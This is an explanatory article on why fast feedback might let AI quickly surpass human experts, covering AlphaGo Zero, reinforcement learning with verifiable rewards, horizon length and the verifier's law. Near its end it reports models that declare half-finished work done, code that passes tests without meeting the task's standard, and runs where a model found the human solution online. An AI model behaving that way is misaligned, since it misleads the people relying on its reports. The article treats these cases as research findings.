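# Rapid AI capability gains in domains with fast feedback, from games to financial markets

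## What is the claim that fast feedback could make AI superhuman quickly?

Several writers on artificial intelligence argue that where a system can try something, get a score at once and try again, it can soon pass the best human experts. They base this on how much feedback differs between activities. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself finds out in about a minute whether it has won, while someone who founds a company may wait years to find out whether an early decision was right, and by then so much else has happened that the outcome is only weak evidence about that decision. Financial trading also seems to offer fast feedback. A bolder version of the claim is that mastering one such activity could speed up AI progress everywhere.

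The Google-owned laboratory DeepMind presented the Go program, AlphaGo Zero, in 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it took about 0.4 seconds to choose each move during training. A game of Go lasts about 200 moves on average, according to Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?*, a blog essay on where AI developers can find rewards to train on, so each game took about 80 seconds. The program played 4.9 million games in three days. By comparison, a founder whose companies each take eight years to succeed or fail gets perhaps five attempts in a working life.

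### Learning from a score

AlphaGo Zero learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions without being shown the right ones, receives a score for how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The rule it uses to choose each action is called its policy and is usually a neural network. In Go, the policy takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for every possible move. The score is called the reward signal. AlphaGo Zero's was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of each game.

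An episode is one complete attempt, from start to reward. *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. The feedback delay is the time between an action and the reward used to evaluate it. In AlphaGo Zero's games, this delay was about 80 seconds for the opening move and almost zero for the last one.

Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves. Silver and colleagues argue that data from human experts is expensive, sometimes unreliable, and may limit how good a system can become. A system that learns from its own results doesn't have this limit in principle, which is why people who write about fast feedback talk about surpassing human experts, not just matching them.

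AlphaGo Zero learned through self-play, improving by playing against copies of itself, starting from random moves. In self-play, the opponent requires only computing time and gets stronger as the learner does, so most games are close enough to be instructive.

Outside games there is usually no opponent and no final whistle, and the reward has to come from somewhere else. A verifier is a procedure that judges an answer without a human. The program Lean, for instance, checks whether a mathematical proof written in its formal language is valid, and a test suite checks whether a piece of software does what it should. Developers now train language models against verifiers of this kind. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly published language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the method. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a fixed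 function checks each answer, and the reward is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the model's answer and α is a fixed positive number. Training then makes rewarded answers more likely. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has a reward model in place of this function: a second network that estimates which answers people would prefer.

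Replacing estimates of human preferences with a verifier has drawbacks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of these methods, explains that a verifier's reward is often less noisy, but correct answers may be rare, in which case most attempts receive no reward. The method also works only where the output can be checked objectively, and even there the check usually covers a narrow part of what makes an answer good. Lean, for example, can verify that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is important.

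An easy-to-verify task is one whose result can be checked quickly, cheaply and automatically. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a bison and broccoli diet, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test for whether it is good for people in general. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He measures neither quantity, so "proportional" isn't meant literally, but the rest of the argument depends on the idea that AI is easier to train on more verifiable tasks.

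### Why trading looks like the next candidate

Trading gives reinforcement learning a ready-made numerical reward, which is the trader's profit or loss with some adjustment for the risk taken. *Markets as the ultimate RL environment*, a 2026 essay by the blogger JonLuca, points out that this avoids a problem engineers face in other domains. A company training a self-driving car, for example, must choose by hand how many points the car loses for passing a little too close to a curb or braking too hard, and a poor choice trains the wrong behaviour. A trade that opens and closes within seconds produces its reward within seconds, and no human has to judge whether the trade was good.

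The idea predates current language models. In *Learning to Trade with Reinforcement Learning*, WildML compared learning to trade to training agents for multiplayer games, and complained that academic deep-learning researchers had largely stayed away from trading.

JonLuca reports that most practitioners at serious funds distrust reinforcement learning as too brittle for real use. He also notes that prices move for many reasons unrelated to the trader's skill, and that when a program finds a dependable way to make money, its own orders help to make the opportunity disappear. These problems affect how much a learner can get out of the feedback, but they don't slow the feedback down.

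### The argument in three claims

Enthusiasm about fast feedback tends to run several statements together. Pulled apart, they are these:

1. The feedback claim: a certain domain gives fast, cheap feedback.
2. The mastery claim: so an AI system can become superhuman in that domain quickly.
3. The takeoff claim: so AI progress as a whole could become very fast.

Each "so" marks an inference that needs its own support. A person can accept that trading gives fast feedback but reject the claim that AI will master it, or accept both and see no reason to expect anything dramatic outside finance.

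The feedback claim is only about the domain, and one could nearly settle it by measuring how long feedback takes and how much it costs. The claim is false if the reward comes late, if each attempt costs serious money, or if a human has to do the judging. Less obviously, it is also false if the fast feedback measures something other than what one wanted to know. For example, a founder can check sales figures quickly and cheaply every morning, but can't tell from them whether the company will exist in ten years.

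The mastery claim can fail even when the feedback claim is true. As Educating Silicon points out, a verifier that answers only yes or no doesn't show how to correct a failed attempt. A learner that almost never succeeds may therefore learn little from a million quick attempts. In other domains, luck affects results far more than skill does, so a good decision often scores worse than a bad one. In either case, the system might stall below the best humans or pass them only after decades of work. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem that meets his five conditions within a few years, but fast checking is only one of those conditions.

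### What "superhuman" and "quickly" mean

A system is superhuman at a task if it is reliably better than the best human experts at that task. Reliability matters because a single win can be luck, especially in trading, where someone will outperform everyone else in any given month. The task also has to be stated, since even a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division. AlphaGo Zero was shown to be superhuman at Go indirectly, by winning 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, under the time limits used in the Lee Sedol match. This comparison was possible because two Go programs can play each other. It is much less clear what an equivalent match would be for two investors or two founders.

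"Quickly" is the more slippery word, because people use it of three different lengths of time.

Training time is how long the final training run takes on the machines, and it depends heavily on hardware. AlphaGo Zero's took three days. Its 4.9 million games would have taken about twelve years if played one after another at 80 seconds each, so about 1,500 games must have been running at once. For AlphaZero, the successor program that learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate the games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

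Such a run also takes years of research to prepare. AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours, but it came at least 22 years after researchers began trying to get neural networks to learn chess. In 1995, Sebastian Thrun published NeuroChess, a program that still relied on 175 features chosen by hand.

Calendar time is the time between two dates, such as when a lab starts work on a domain and when its system beats the experts. It includes the research and the failed training runs as well as the successful one. "AI mastered chess in nine hours" refers to training time, but readers easily mistake that for calendar time.

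A good reply in defense of the mastery claim is that research done once need not be repeated. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for all three of AlphaZero's games, apart from one parameter that they scaled to the number of legal moves, so the third game took little work beyond the training run itself. If a new domain is similar enough to the old ones, mastering it could take little longer than the training. How closely trading resembles chess therefore matters, because where they differ, years of research would be needed again.

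### What a takeoff would be

In discussions of AI, a takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans across most tasks. It is rapid if it takes months or less of calendar time. Other writers use different start and end points. In his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson asks how long it will take to get from "significantly capable" AI to billions of systems that can each do virtually any cognitive task a human can. He writes that a month would be fast and 50 years slow. His main measure starts well before human level, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, and ends when it could automate 100%.

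According to a summary by the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson put that stretch at about three years in his central forecast and guessed that going from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would take another one to twelve months. Only this last interval is a takeoff in the sense used here. Davidson also distinguishes what AI systems can do from their effects on the world, since regulation or a shortage of physical equipment could delay those effects for decades after the abilities exist.

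Mastery of one domain can lead to a takeoff only if something connects that domain to the rest. One candidate is transfer, which means improvement on tasks that a system was not trained on. AlphaZero's learning method was general, but the skill it produced was specific to each game. The same algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each, so hours of chess did nothing for the copy that played Go. Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles*, distinguishes systems that do well at many tasks because developers optimised them for each one from systems that can take on new tasks with little or no specific training because they generalise from earlier experience. Success in one domain counts as progress in the others only if the system generalises.

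JonLuca expects what a model learns from markets to transfer to other domains. He thinks a lab that went into finance only to build a better hedge fund would be thinking too small, because a model trained against markets would have to become better at understanding the world. Educating Silicon, written when OpenAI's o1 (late 2024) was the newest reasoning model, reported little transfer up to that point and suggested that developers might have to collect rewards separately for each domain.

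Besides transfer, there are other possible connections. The mastered domain might be AI research itself, or trading profits might pay for more computing power. These routes can also fail, even if the system is as good as promised. Astral Codex Ten describes the sceptics' picture, in which a vast number of capable AI researchers finish all the work they can do at a keyboard and then wait for a long training run to end or a new chip factory to open.

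Some people accept only part of the argument. In *Verifiability*, a short essay from November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy accepts the feedback and mastery claims for mathematics, code and other puzzles with correct answers. He argues that an AI system can practise such tasks and may pass the top experts at them. For everything else, he thinks developers must rely on imitation or hope that skill generalises, and he expects creative and strategic work to lag. Wei likewise predicts a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at the rest. Both hold a strong form of the mastery claim without inferring the takeoff claim from it. Someone could just as coherently think that markets are far too noisy for a program to master quickly, and still expect a takeoff because AI systems are learning to do AI research.

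## How does a stream of rewards become skill, and what sets the speed?

A reinforcement learning system improves through thousands of small updates. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason, went through 10,400. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of efficient ways to train large models by the AI company Thinking Machines, each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. The whole run therefore took about 5.3 million attempts, close to the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in training.

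### One training update

A model might make eight attempts at a maths question with a known answer. It writes each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing at random according to the policy's probabilities, so the eight answers differ. A verifier gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest. If two are correct, the training program subtracts a baseline, here the group's average score of 0.25, which leaves +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. It then adjusts the network to make the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those numbers. The slightly changed model moves on to new questions.

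The policy gradient is the formula for that adjustment:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, and *J* is the policy's average reward. The left side, ∇*J*, is the direction of weight change that raises *J* fastest. On the right, *s* is the state (the board position, or the question plus the answer so far), *a* is the action taken there, and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability the policy gave that action. The term ∇ log π(*a*|*s*) is the change in the weights that makes the action more likely. *R* is the reward for the attempt, *b* is the baseline, and 𝔼 means an average over many attempts, with the terms for each attempt's actions added together. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* uses *s* and *a* for single tokens and keeps *x* and *y*, the prompt and answer in the Tulu 3 formula, for whole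 attempts.

The formula does not depend on where *R* comes from, so the same method can serve very different domains. *R* could come from a proof checker, a finished game or a brokerage account.

The baseline doesn't change the average direction of the updates, because probabilities must sum to one and pushing all actions up equally has no net effect. But the baseline does remove a lot of noise. If every attempt at a game scored between 90 and 110, each update without a baseline would push hard towards whatever the system had just done, and the useful signal would be a small difference between large pushes.

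A remaining weakness is that *R* applies to the whole attempt, so if a correct answer contains a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too. Detours turn up more often among the failures, but this pattern emerges only over many attempts. Working out which actions deserve the reward is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as attempts get longer.

### When a reward teaches nothing

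If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, every *R* − *b* is 0, and the weights don't change. The same happens if all eight succeed. A yes/no reward is therefore useful only when a group contains both outcomes. For a success rate *p*, the probability of this is 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. At a success rate of 1%, that is about 8%, so the other 92% of groups use computer time without changing the weights.

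One can also count the information in bits. A yes/no result carries at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which peaks at one bit when success and failure are equally likely. For *k* attempts at a question the limit is *k* times that. As *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*(2026) points out, the attempts themselves contain far more data than this, but most of it is noise as far as the task is concerned.

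| Success rate | Groups of eight with both outcomes | Most information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.01 bits |
| 1% | 8% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 57% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 99% | 1 bit |
| 99% | 8% | 0.08 bits |

Self-play stays near the 50% row automatically because the opponents are evenly matched. In most other domains, someone has to supply tasks of the right difficulty and replace them with harder ones as the system improves. Researchers call this series of tasks a curriculum.

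In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school maths problems so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next, and rewarded only the final answer. Their small language model initially solved 83% of single problems but only 35% of pairs and 3.6% of chains of five. Training on chains of five alone brought no improvement on long chains, since the model hardly ever earned a reward. Training on a random mix of lengths, with the same amount of computing, did no better. Training in stages, from single problems up to chains of five, raised the score on pairs to 58.5% and on chains of five to 9.8%. Each stage made the next one learnable. After training on chains of up to three, the model's score on chains of four had already risen from 6.7% to 15.6%.

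Although 9.8% is far from mastery, the comparison between training methods matters more here than the final score. The gap is likely to widen on longer tasks because full chains rarely succeed. If each step succeeds half the time, a chain of 20 succeeds about once in a million attempts. Motwani and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that training in stages needs exponentially fewer attempts than training on the full chain from the start. They also found that long chains require more than accuracy on each step, and carrying a result forward seems to be a separate skill. If errors were independent, an 83% success rate on single problems would give 69% on pairs, about twice the rate the untrained model achieved.

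### The arithmetic of speed

Once the rewards are informative, the time that training needs is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{N \times d}{P}$$

where *N* is the number of episodes, *d* is the feedback delay and *P* is the number of copies running in parallel. Take five million episodes, about what AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero each used. At Go's pace of 80 seconds a game, with 1,500 games running at once, they take about three days. Now let the reward be a company's quarterly results, and let the system run 1,000 companies in parallel. Five million quarters divided by 1,000 is 5,000 quarters, or 1,250 years.

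Adding copies helps less than the formula suggests. Each update changes the policy that makes the next attempts, so training can't take less time than the number of updates multiplied by the delay. At one update per quarter, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take 2,600 years, no matter how many companies ran in parallel. Developers can make fewer updates with more attempts in each, but beyond some batch size the extra attempts mostly repeat information already in the others.

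The number of episodes depends heavily on luck. Suppose two policies differ in average reward by Δ, and the reward from a single episode typically strays from its average by σ. After *n* episodes of each policy, the measured difference has an error of about σ√(2/*n*). For the true difference to be twice that error, a common minimum for telling signal from noise, one needs

$$n \approx 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

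episodes of each. A program that wins 55% of its games takes about 800 games to tell apart from one that wins 50%. At 51% against 50% it takes about 20,000. Halving the difference quadruples the work, and so does doubling the noise, which is bad news for trading, where returns are mostly noise.

Training follows the same rule, because each update is an average over noisy attempts. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, note that if the variance of the policy gradient rises by some factor, increasing the number of samples by the same factor exactly compensates. The formula contains a square because variance is the square of the noise. For the imaginary companies, suppose a better policy adds one percentage point to quarterly growth, while growth ordinarily swings by ten points. Before any learning has happened, finding out which of two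 policies is better would then take 800 company-quarters of each.

### Effective horizon length

Feedback delay counts only waiting time. A broader quantity, effective horizon length, is how much experience a learner must process, on average, to get one useful piece of feedback. It grows when rewards come late, and also when they are rare or noisy. The idea became prominent through a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, written while she worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, of when "transformative" AI, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, might arrive. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation needed to train such a system as

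$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. *F* is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is roughly the processing that matches a second of human thought. *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and *P* is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model. The model needs *KP*^α pieces of feedback, where the constants *K* and α describe how the need for data grows with model size. Cotra's central guess for *F* was about 10¹⁶, somewhat above her estimate for the human brain, and for *P* about 3 × 10¹⁴.

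She called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the choice of *H* can multiply the estimated computation by tens of millions. Her median estimates ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending on the horizon. She also warned against inferring *H* from the length of a task. A customer service call lasts minutes, but much of what a model must learn to handle one is how to produce sensible English, and it gets feedback on that with nearly every word.

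The forecast's headline estimate put transformative AI around the 2050s. By 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considered that decades too late. It attributes the error mainly to the assumed rate at which better algorithms make computing power go further. Cotra and later Davidson had assumed about 30% a year, while measurements by the research group Epoch AI suggested about 200%. The choice of horizon turned out to matter less to the date, because the middle option, hours to days, gave nearly the same answer as the average of all the options. The retrospective also considers horizons of years unlikely to be necessary, because most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do. It rules out the shortest option, seconds, because AI systems were by then completing tasks that take people hours. Both arguments are only indirect evidence about *H*,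 because they concern how long a person needs for a task, not how much experience a learner needs per piece of feedback.

### What experiments say about longer horizons

Hilton and colleagues tested the horizon part of Cotra's formula directly. In their simplest set-up, a program sees a handwritten digit, guesses which one it is, and immediately gets 1 or 0. Each digit is unrelated to the one before. The researchers then spoiled the credit assignment on purpose. They had the algorithm credit every reward to earlier guesses as well, over a horizon *h* that they varied from 1 to 256 steps. The task stayed the same, and only the link between guess and reward became blurred. The number of guesses needed to reach 99% accuracy closely followed a straight line,

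$$N(h) \approx A + B\,h$$

where *A* is the cost of learning to read digits and *Bh* is the cost of sorting out which guess earned what. The fit was worse at short horizons and for larger models.

Cotra's formula has no *A*, so doubling the horizon doubles the training required. In the experiment, that holds only when *Bh* is much larger than *A*, and Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether realistic tasks ever reach that point. A longer horizon increased the training required at every model size but left the exponent, which sets how fast that requirement grows with size, largely unchanged. A model that plays the video game Dota 2 one against one needs about 2,000 times as much training as an equally large model that reads digits with a horizon of one step. Hilton and colleagues think horizon length is a plausible reason for the difference.

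Their digit task leaves out the exploration that makes long tasks hard in practice, since each guess gets a reward whatever came before it. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave language models tasks that did require exploration. The tasks had identical rules and reasoning and differed only in how many actions they took to finish. Greater length alone made training severely unstable, partly because the models seldom succeeded by chance and partly because credit assignment got harder. So the straight line probably understates how hard it is to train directly on long tasks.

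In the same experiments, training became stable again when the researchers let a model use bundled actions, each covering several steps, or when they split the goal into subgoals. Both methods shorten the horizon that the learner faces without shortening the task. According to *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, both worked on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

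Researchers are getting better at predicting how many episodes a new domain will need, at least in games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) fitted curves to low-compute training runs in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. The curves accurately predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much computation.

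### How much a model learns per unit of compute

Current language models start with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Every token of that text provides feedback. Reinforcement learning gives only one reward per attempt, and an attempt may be many thousands of tokens long.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a token of pretraining text supplies at most 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning problem that takes 10,000 tokens to answer supplies at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. An hour-long software task might use a million tokens, which makes the figure a hundred times lower. Overall, he estimates that reinforcement learning yields 1,000 to 1,000,000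 times less information per unit of computation than pretraining, and the gap grows as tasks get longer. He quotes the writer Steve Newman on training models to manage month-long projects, which would yield one bit per month.

If reinforcement learning conveys as little information as this arithmetic implies, a model should need few parameters to store what it learns. Thinking Machines tested this by freezing an eight-billion-parameter model and training only a small add-on, with about three million parameters, on maths problems. This worked as well as training the entire network. By the same arithmetic, all the rewards in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training come to 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte.

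*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay replying to Ord's argument, observes that reinforcement learning still often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, with strong gains sometimes after ten. The essay's explanation is that the few bits a reward supplies are highly relevant to the task. Nearly everything a model learns from predicting text has no bearing on whether it can, say, fix a given piece of software, while a reward for fixing the software concerns only that. Ord's argument allows for this, since his numbers are upper limits and he notes that some bits are worth much more than others. The essay calls its explanation speculative, but it does account for a result that a count of bits alone would not predict. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token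 by token usually works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it supplies far more bits.

A capable teacher can supply bits of information that are both plentiful and relevant. In distillation, a stronger model grades every token that a weaker one writes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in which distillation reached 74.4% on AIME, a hard American school maths competition, in 1,800 hours of chip time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 hours. This is of limited help to the mastery claim, because somebody must first train the teacher. Distillation spreads an existing skill with little compute, but going beyond every available teacher still takes some other source of feedback.

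How much models gain from more reinforcement learning is disputed. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared OpenAI's published charts and concluded that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model compute 100 times longer on each answer. Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts the general pattern but doubts the number. It rests on slopes read from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and in one comparison at a much smaller scale, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope. Ord's ratio may therefore apply only to the methods of 2024 and 2025.

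### Can short tasks stand in for long experience?

The main objection to horizon arithmetic is that nobody has to learn a long task from long attempts alone. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of research done at Epoch AI, grants that running a company might have a horizon 100 million times longer than balancing a pole on one's hand. But a developer can do most of the training on short tasks or text and use only a little long-horizon data at the end. Similarly, much of what a manager learns comes from conversations and small decisions whose results show within days. Plugging the full length of the task into Cotra's formula therefore overestimates the compute needed for training. The summary tentatively concludes that the horizon can't be used for numerical forecasts at all, since nobody knows how to split a long task into its short parts and weigh them.

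Learning from scratch takes a lot of experience. On StarPilot, a space-shooter game, Hilton and colleagues estimate that even an infinitely large network would need 18 million interactions to reach a score that a person reaches after a few rounds, about 10,000 times as many. They call the comparison unfair because the person already knows how to see. Pretraining gives a model a comparable head start. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) isolates the effect with a toy problem, working out whether a string contains an odd or even number of a certain symbol. This is very hard for networks to learn directly but easy to learn from worked steps. After pretraining on text that only sometimes showed the steps, a model wrote them out about as rarely as the text did, and was right when it did so. Reinforcement learning then only had to make the model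 write out the steps more often.

Learning from rewards also requires the head start that pretraining provides. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that rewards can change a pretrained model only slightly, and that a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Developers therefore add a stage of "mid-training" on examples of the behaviour they want, until the model succeeds often enough to learn from rewards.

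Recent results are mixed on whether skill at short tasks carries over to long ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, models trained on shortened tasks often handled longer versions with no further training. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that larger models carry out more steps in a row before failing, though it used an artificial task that leaves out much of what goes wrong in real work. *KLong* (2026) reports large gains on very long tasks from training a model to imitate pieces of long attempts, then having it practise under gradually extended time limits.

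*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (October 2026) reports contrary evidence. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, learned from demonstrations to complete four-step workflows perfectly, but it completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none with sixteen steps. In the eight-step tasks, it chose the right action after the fourth step only 69% of the time, even when every earlier step had been done correctly for it. At that rate, it would get all four remaining steps right about 22% of the time, so this weakness accounts for nearly all the failures. The result may not carry over to the largest systems, because the model was so small and learned from demonstrations instead of rewards. But those systems also struggle with long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (August 2026), a survey, describes leading models that solve research-level problems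 in one go but, on jobs lasting hours, lose track of an earlier decision or declare half-finished work done.

If the objection holds, the time estimates for slow domains change a great deal. Learning from quarterly results would take two and a half years if a model needed only ten updates, and 250 years if it needed a thousand, compared with 2,600 years for the number of updates used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each update would also require the same policy to run hundreds of companies, and the starting model would already have to be able to make a company succeed occasionally.

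## What must a domain offer besides fast feedback?

A domain that returns results within seconds can still be a poor place to learn. In his 2025 essay on the verifier's law, Wei names speed as only one of five properties that make it easy to train an AI system on a task:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
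4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks how good the solution really is.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions, beyond accepting or rejecting them.

Feedback can be hard to scale even in mathematics. In theorem-proving experiments, *RLVP* (2026), a study of training signals for AI agents, found that the expensive chips running the model were almost idle while ordinary processors checked each step of the proofs.

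Work done in advance can make a task easier to verify. An answer key lets a program mark a competition maths problem instantly, and good test cases let it do the same for code. Wei also suggests averaging yes/no rewards over many problems to get a graded score, so that a model that solves 30 problems out of 100 ranks above one that solves 20.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by elaborate guess-and-check. A typical problem for it, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one, has all five properties. He notes that such a system can concentrate on a single valuable problem without having to learn anything useful for the next one. Its successes are therefore poor evidence that skill spreads between domains.

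### A law, a tendency or a tautology?

The verifier's law has two parts. The first is that training gets easier as tasks get more verifiable. The second is that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, and no observation could refute this second part. If AI hasn't solved an easily verified task after ten years, a defender can reply that the task was never possible, or that AI will solve it in year eleven. Wei forecasts that AI will solve such tasks within a few years, which rules out the reply about timing, but a defender could still say that the task was impossible.

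The claim about training has more content, though part of it is close to true by definition, because a good training signal is one with little noise and fine gradations. The part that could turn out false is that verifiability matters more than other differences between tasks, such as how much there is to learn.

Wei's evidence is the history of AI benchmarks. Nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties, and AI has solved most of these benchmarks. But he also observes that a benchmark without those properties would be unlikely to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, and it can't show that AI would have done worse on them.

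The blogger Alperen Keles offers splitting large numbers into prime factors as a counterexample to the slogan that AI can learn anything checkable. An answer is easy to check by multiplying the factors, but he doubts that a model could learn the skill from a verifier, because checking a wrong answer doesn't show how wrong it is and researchers know of no pattern to exploit. He proposes "verifiable progress" as the real requirement. His example is compatible with Wei's full list, since factoring lacks a continuous reward, and averaging results over many large numbers doesn't help if the model fails on all of them.

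The verifier's law is best read as a strong tendency. It helps predict where AI will improve first, but it is weak grounds for saying that AI must master a particular task by a particular date.

### Cheap feedback and the special case of board games

Educating Silicon charts domains by how quickly feedback arrives and how much it costs. Games provide fast, cheap feedback. So do the traces that people leave online, such as ad clicks and purchases, which Google, Meta and TikTok have used for years to train their systems. Feedback from activities in the physical world is slow and expensive. A footnote adds that the error rate a task can tolerate is probably also a strong predictor of progress.

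Fast feedback and low costs don't guarantee that AI will master a domain. Language models still couldn't beat NetHack, a dungeon game that costs almost nothing to run, when the essay appeared in late 2024.

Chess and Go have other advantages that explain why self-play works so well in them. Each game is its own perfect simulator and takes little compute to run. Most matches end in a win or a loss, so the results show which player is better, and self-play keeps the two players about equally strong. Matches are short, and a player has few moves to choose from, about 35 per turn in chess and 250 in Go. Researchers also have ways to stop the learner from cycling through policies as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new policy beats the last one but loses to an older one.

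According to Educating Silicon, self-play can solve any two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, given enough resources. That condition can be hard to meet. StarCraft in its standard form is a two-player zero-sum game, but DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, needed records of human play to get started.

### Stable rules, affordable mistakes and a faithful simulator

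The rules must also stay the same while the system learns, a condition that neither Wei nor the chart includes. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, give the example of a personnel manager who has learned from experience that a test picks out good employees. Then the local university lowers its admission standards, and the strongest candidates disappear from the pool. The manager doesn't know this and keeps applying what he or she learned from the earlier applicants.

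The arithmetic of training time puts a number on this condition. If the rules hold for a time τ, a learner with feedback delay *d* and *P* parallel copies can collect at most

$$N_{\max} \approx \frac{P\,\tau}{d}$$

rewards before its lessons go out of date. For the 1,000 imaginary companies with quarterly results, suppose that market conditions last two years. The system then gets 8,000 results. With growth as noisy as assumed earlier, telling a slightly better policy from a worse one takes 1,600 results, so the system could settle five such comparisons before conditions changed. The rules of Go never change, and AlphaGo Zero could have gone on collecting games indefinitely.

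Mistakes must also do little harm. AlphaGo Zero lost 4.9 million games to itself while learning Go, and those losses used only computing time. Medicine can't learn through so many failures because they would injure patients. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could check its long-term effects, and which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Karpathy's short list of conditions, which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, includes a similar one. He wants an environment to be efficient, rewardable and "resettable". Resetting lets a new attempt start afresh, which isn't possible with a patient or a bankrupt company.

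Where real mistakes would be too harmful or expensive, developers turn to simulators, which have to match reality. Educating Silicon cites the board game Diplomacy, in which several players negotiate alliances. One self-play algorithm became superhuman at versions with two players and no alliances, but did poorly in games with several human players because it had learned to break the norms its human allies expected. It had trained against copies of itself, which simulated a two-player opponent perfectly but simulated people badly. Educating Silicon applies similar caution to medicine, suggesting that a very good simulation of biology could reduce how often clinical trials fail but probably wouldn't replace them.

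### Raising the score without doing the task

The remaining condition is that a system can raise its score only by doing the task. Automatic software tests don't seem to fully meet this condition, judging by an August 2025 study from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average and had written tests for their solutions. Without seeing those tests, the model passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none good enough to add to the project.

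Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong in a way the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring these four up to standard, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. METR discarded several other runs because the model had found the human solution online. In the rest, the model couldn't have tailored its code to the tests because it had never seen them, so the code passed but fell short of the standard because of what the tests left out.

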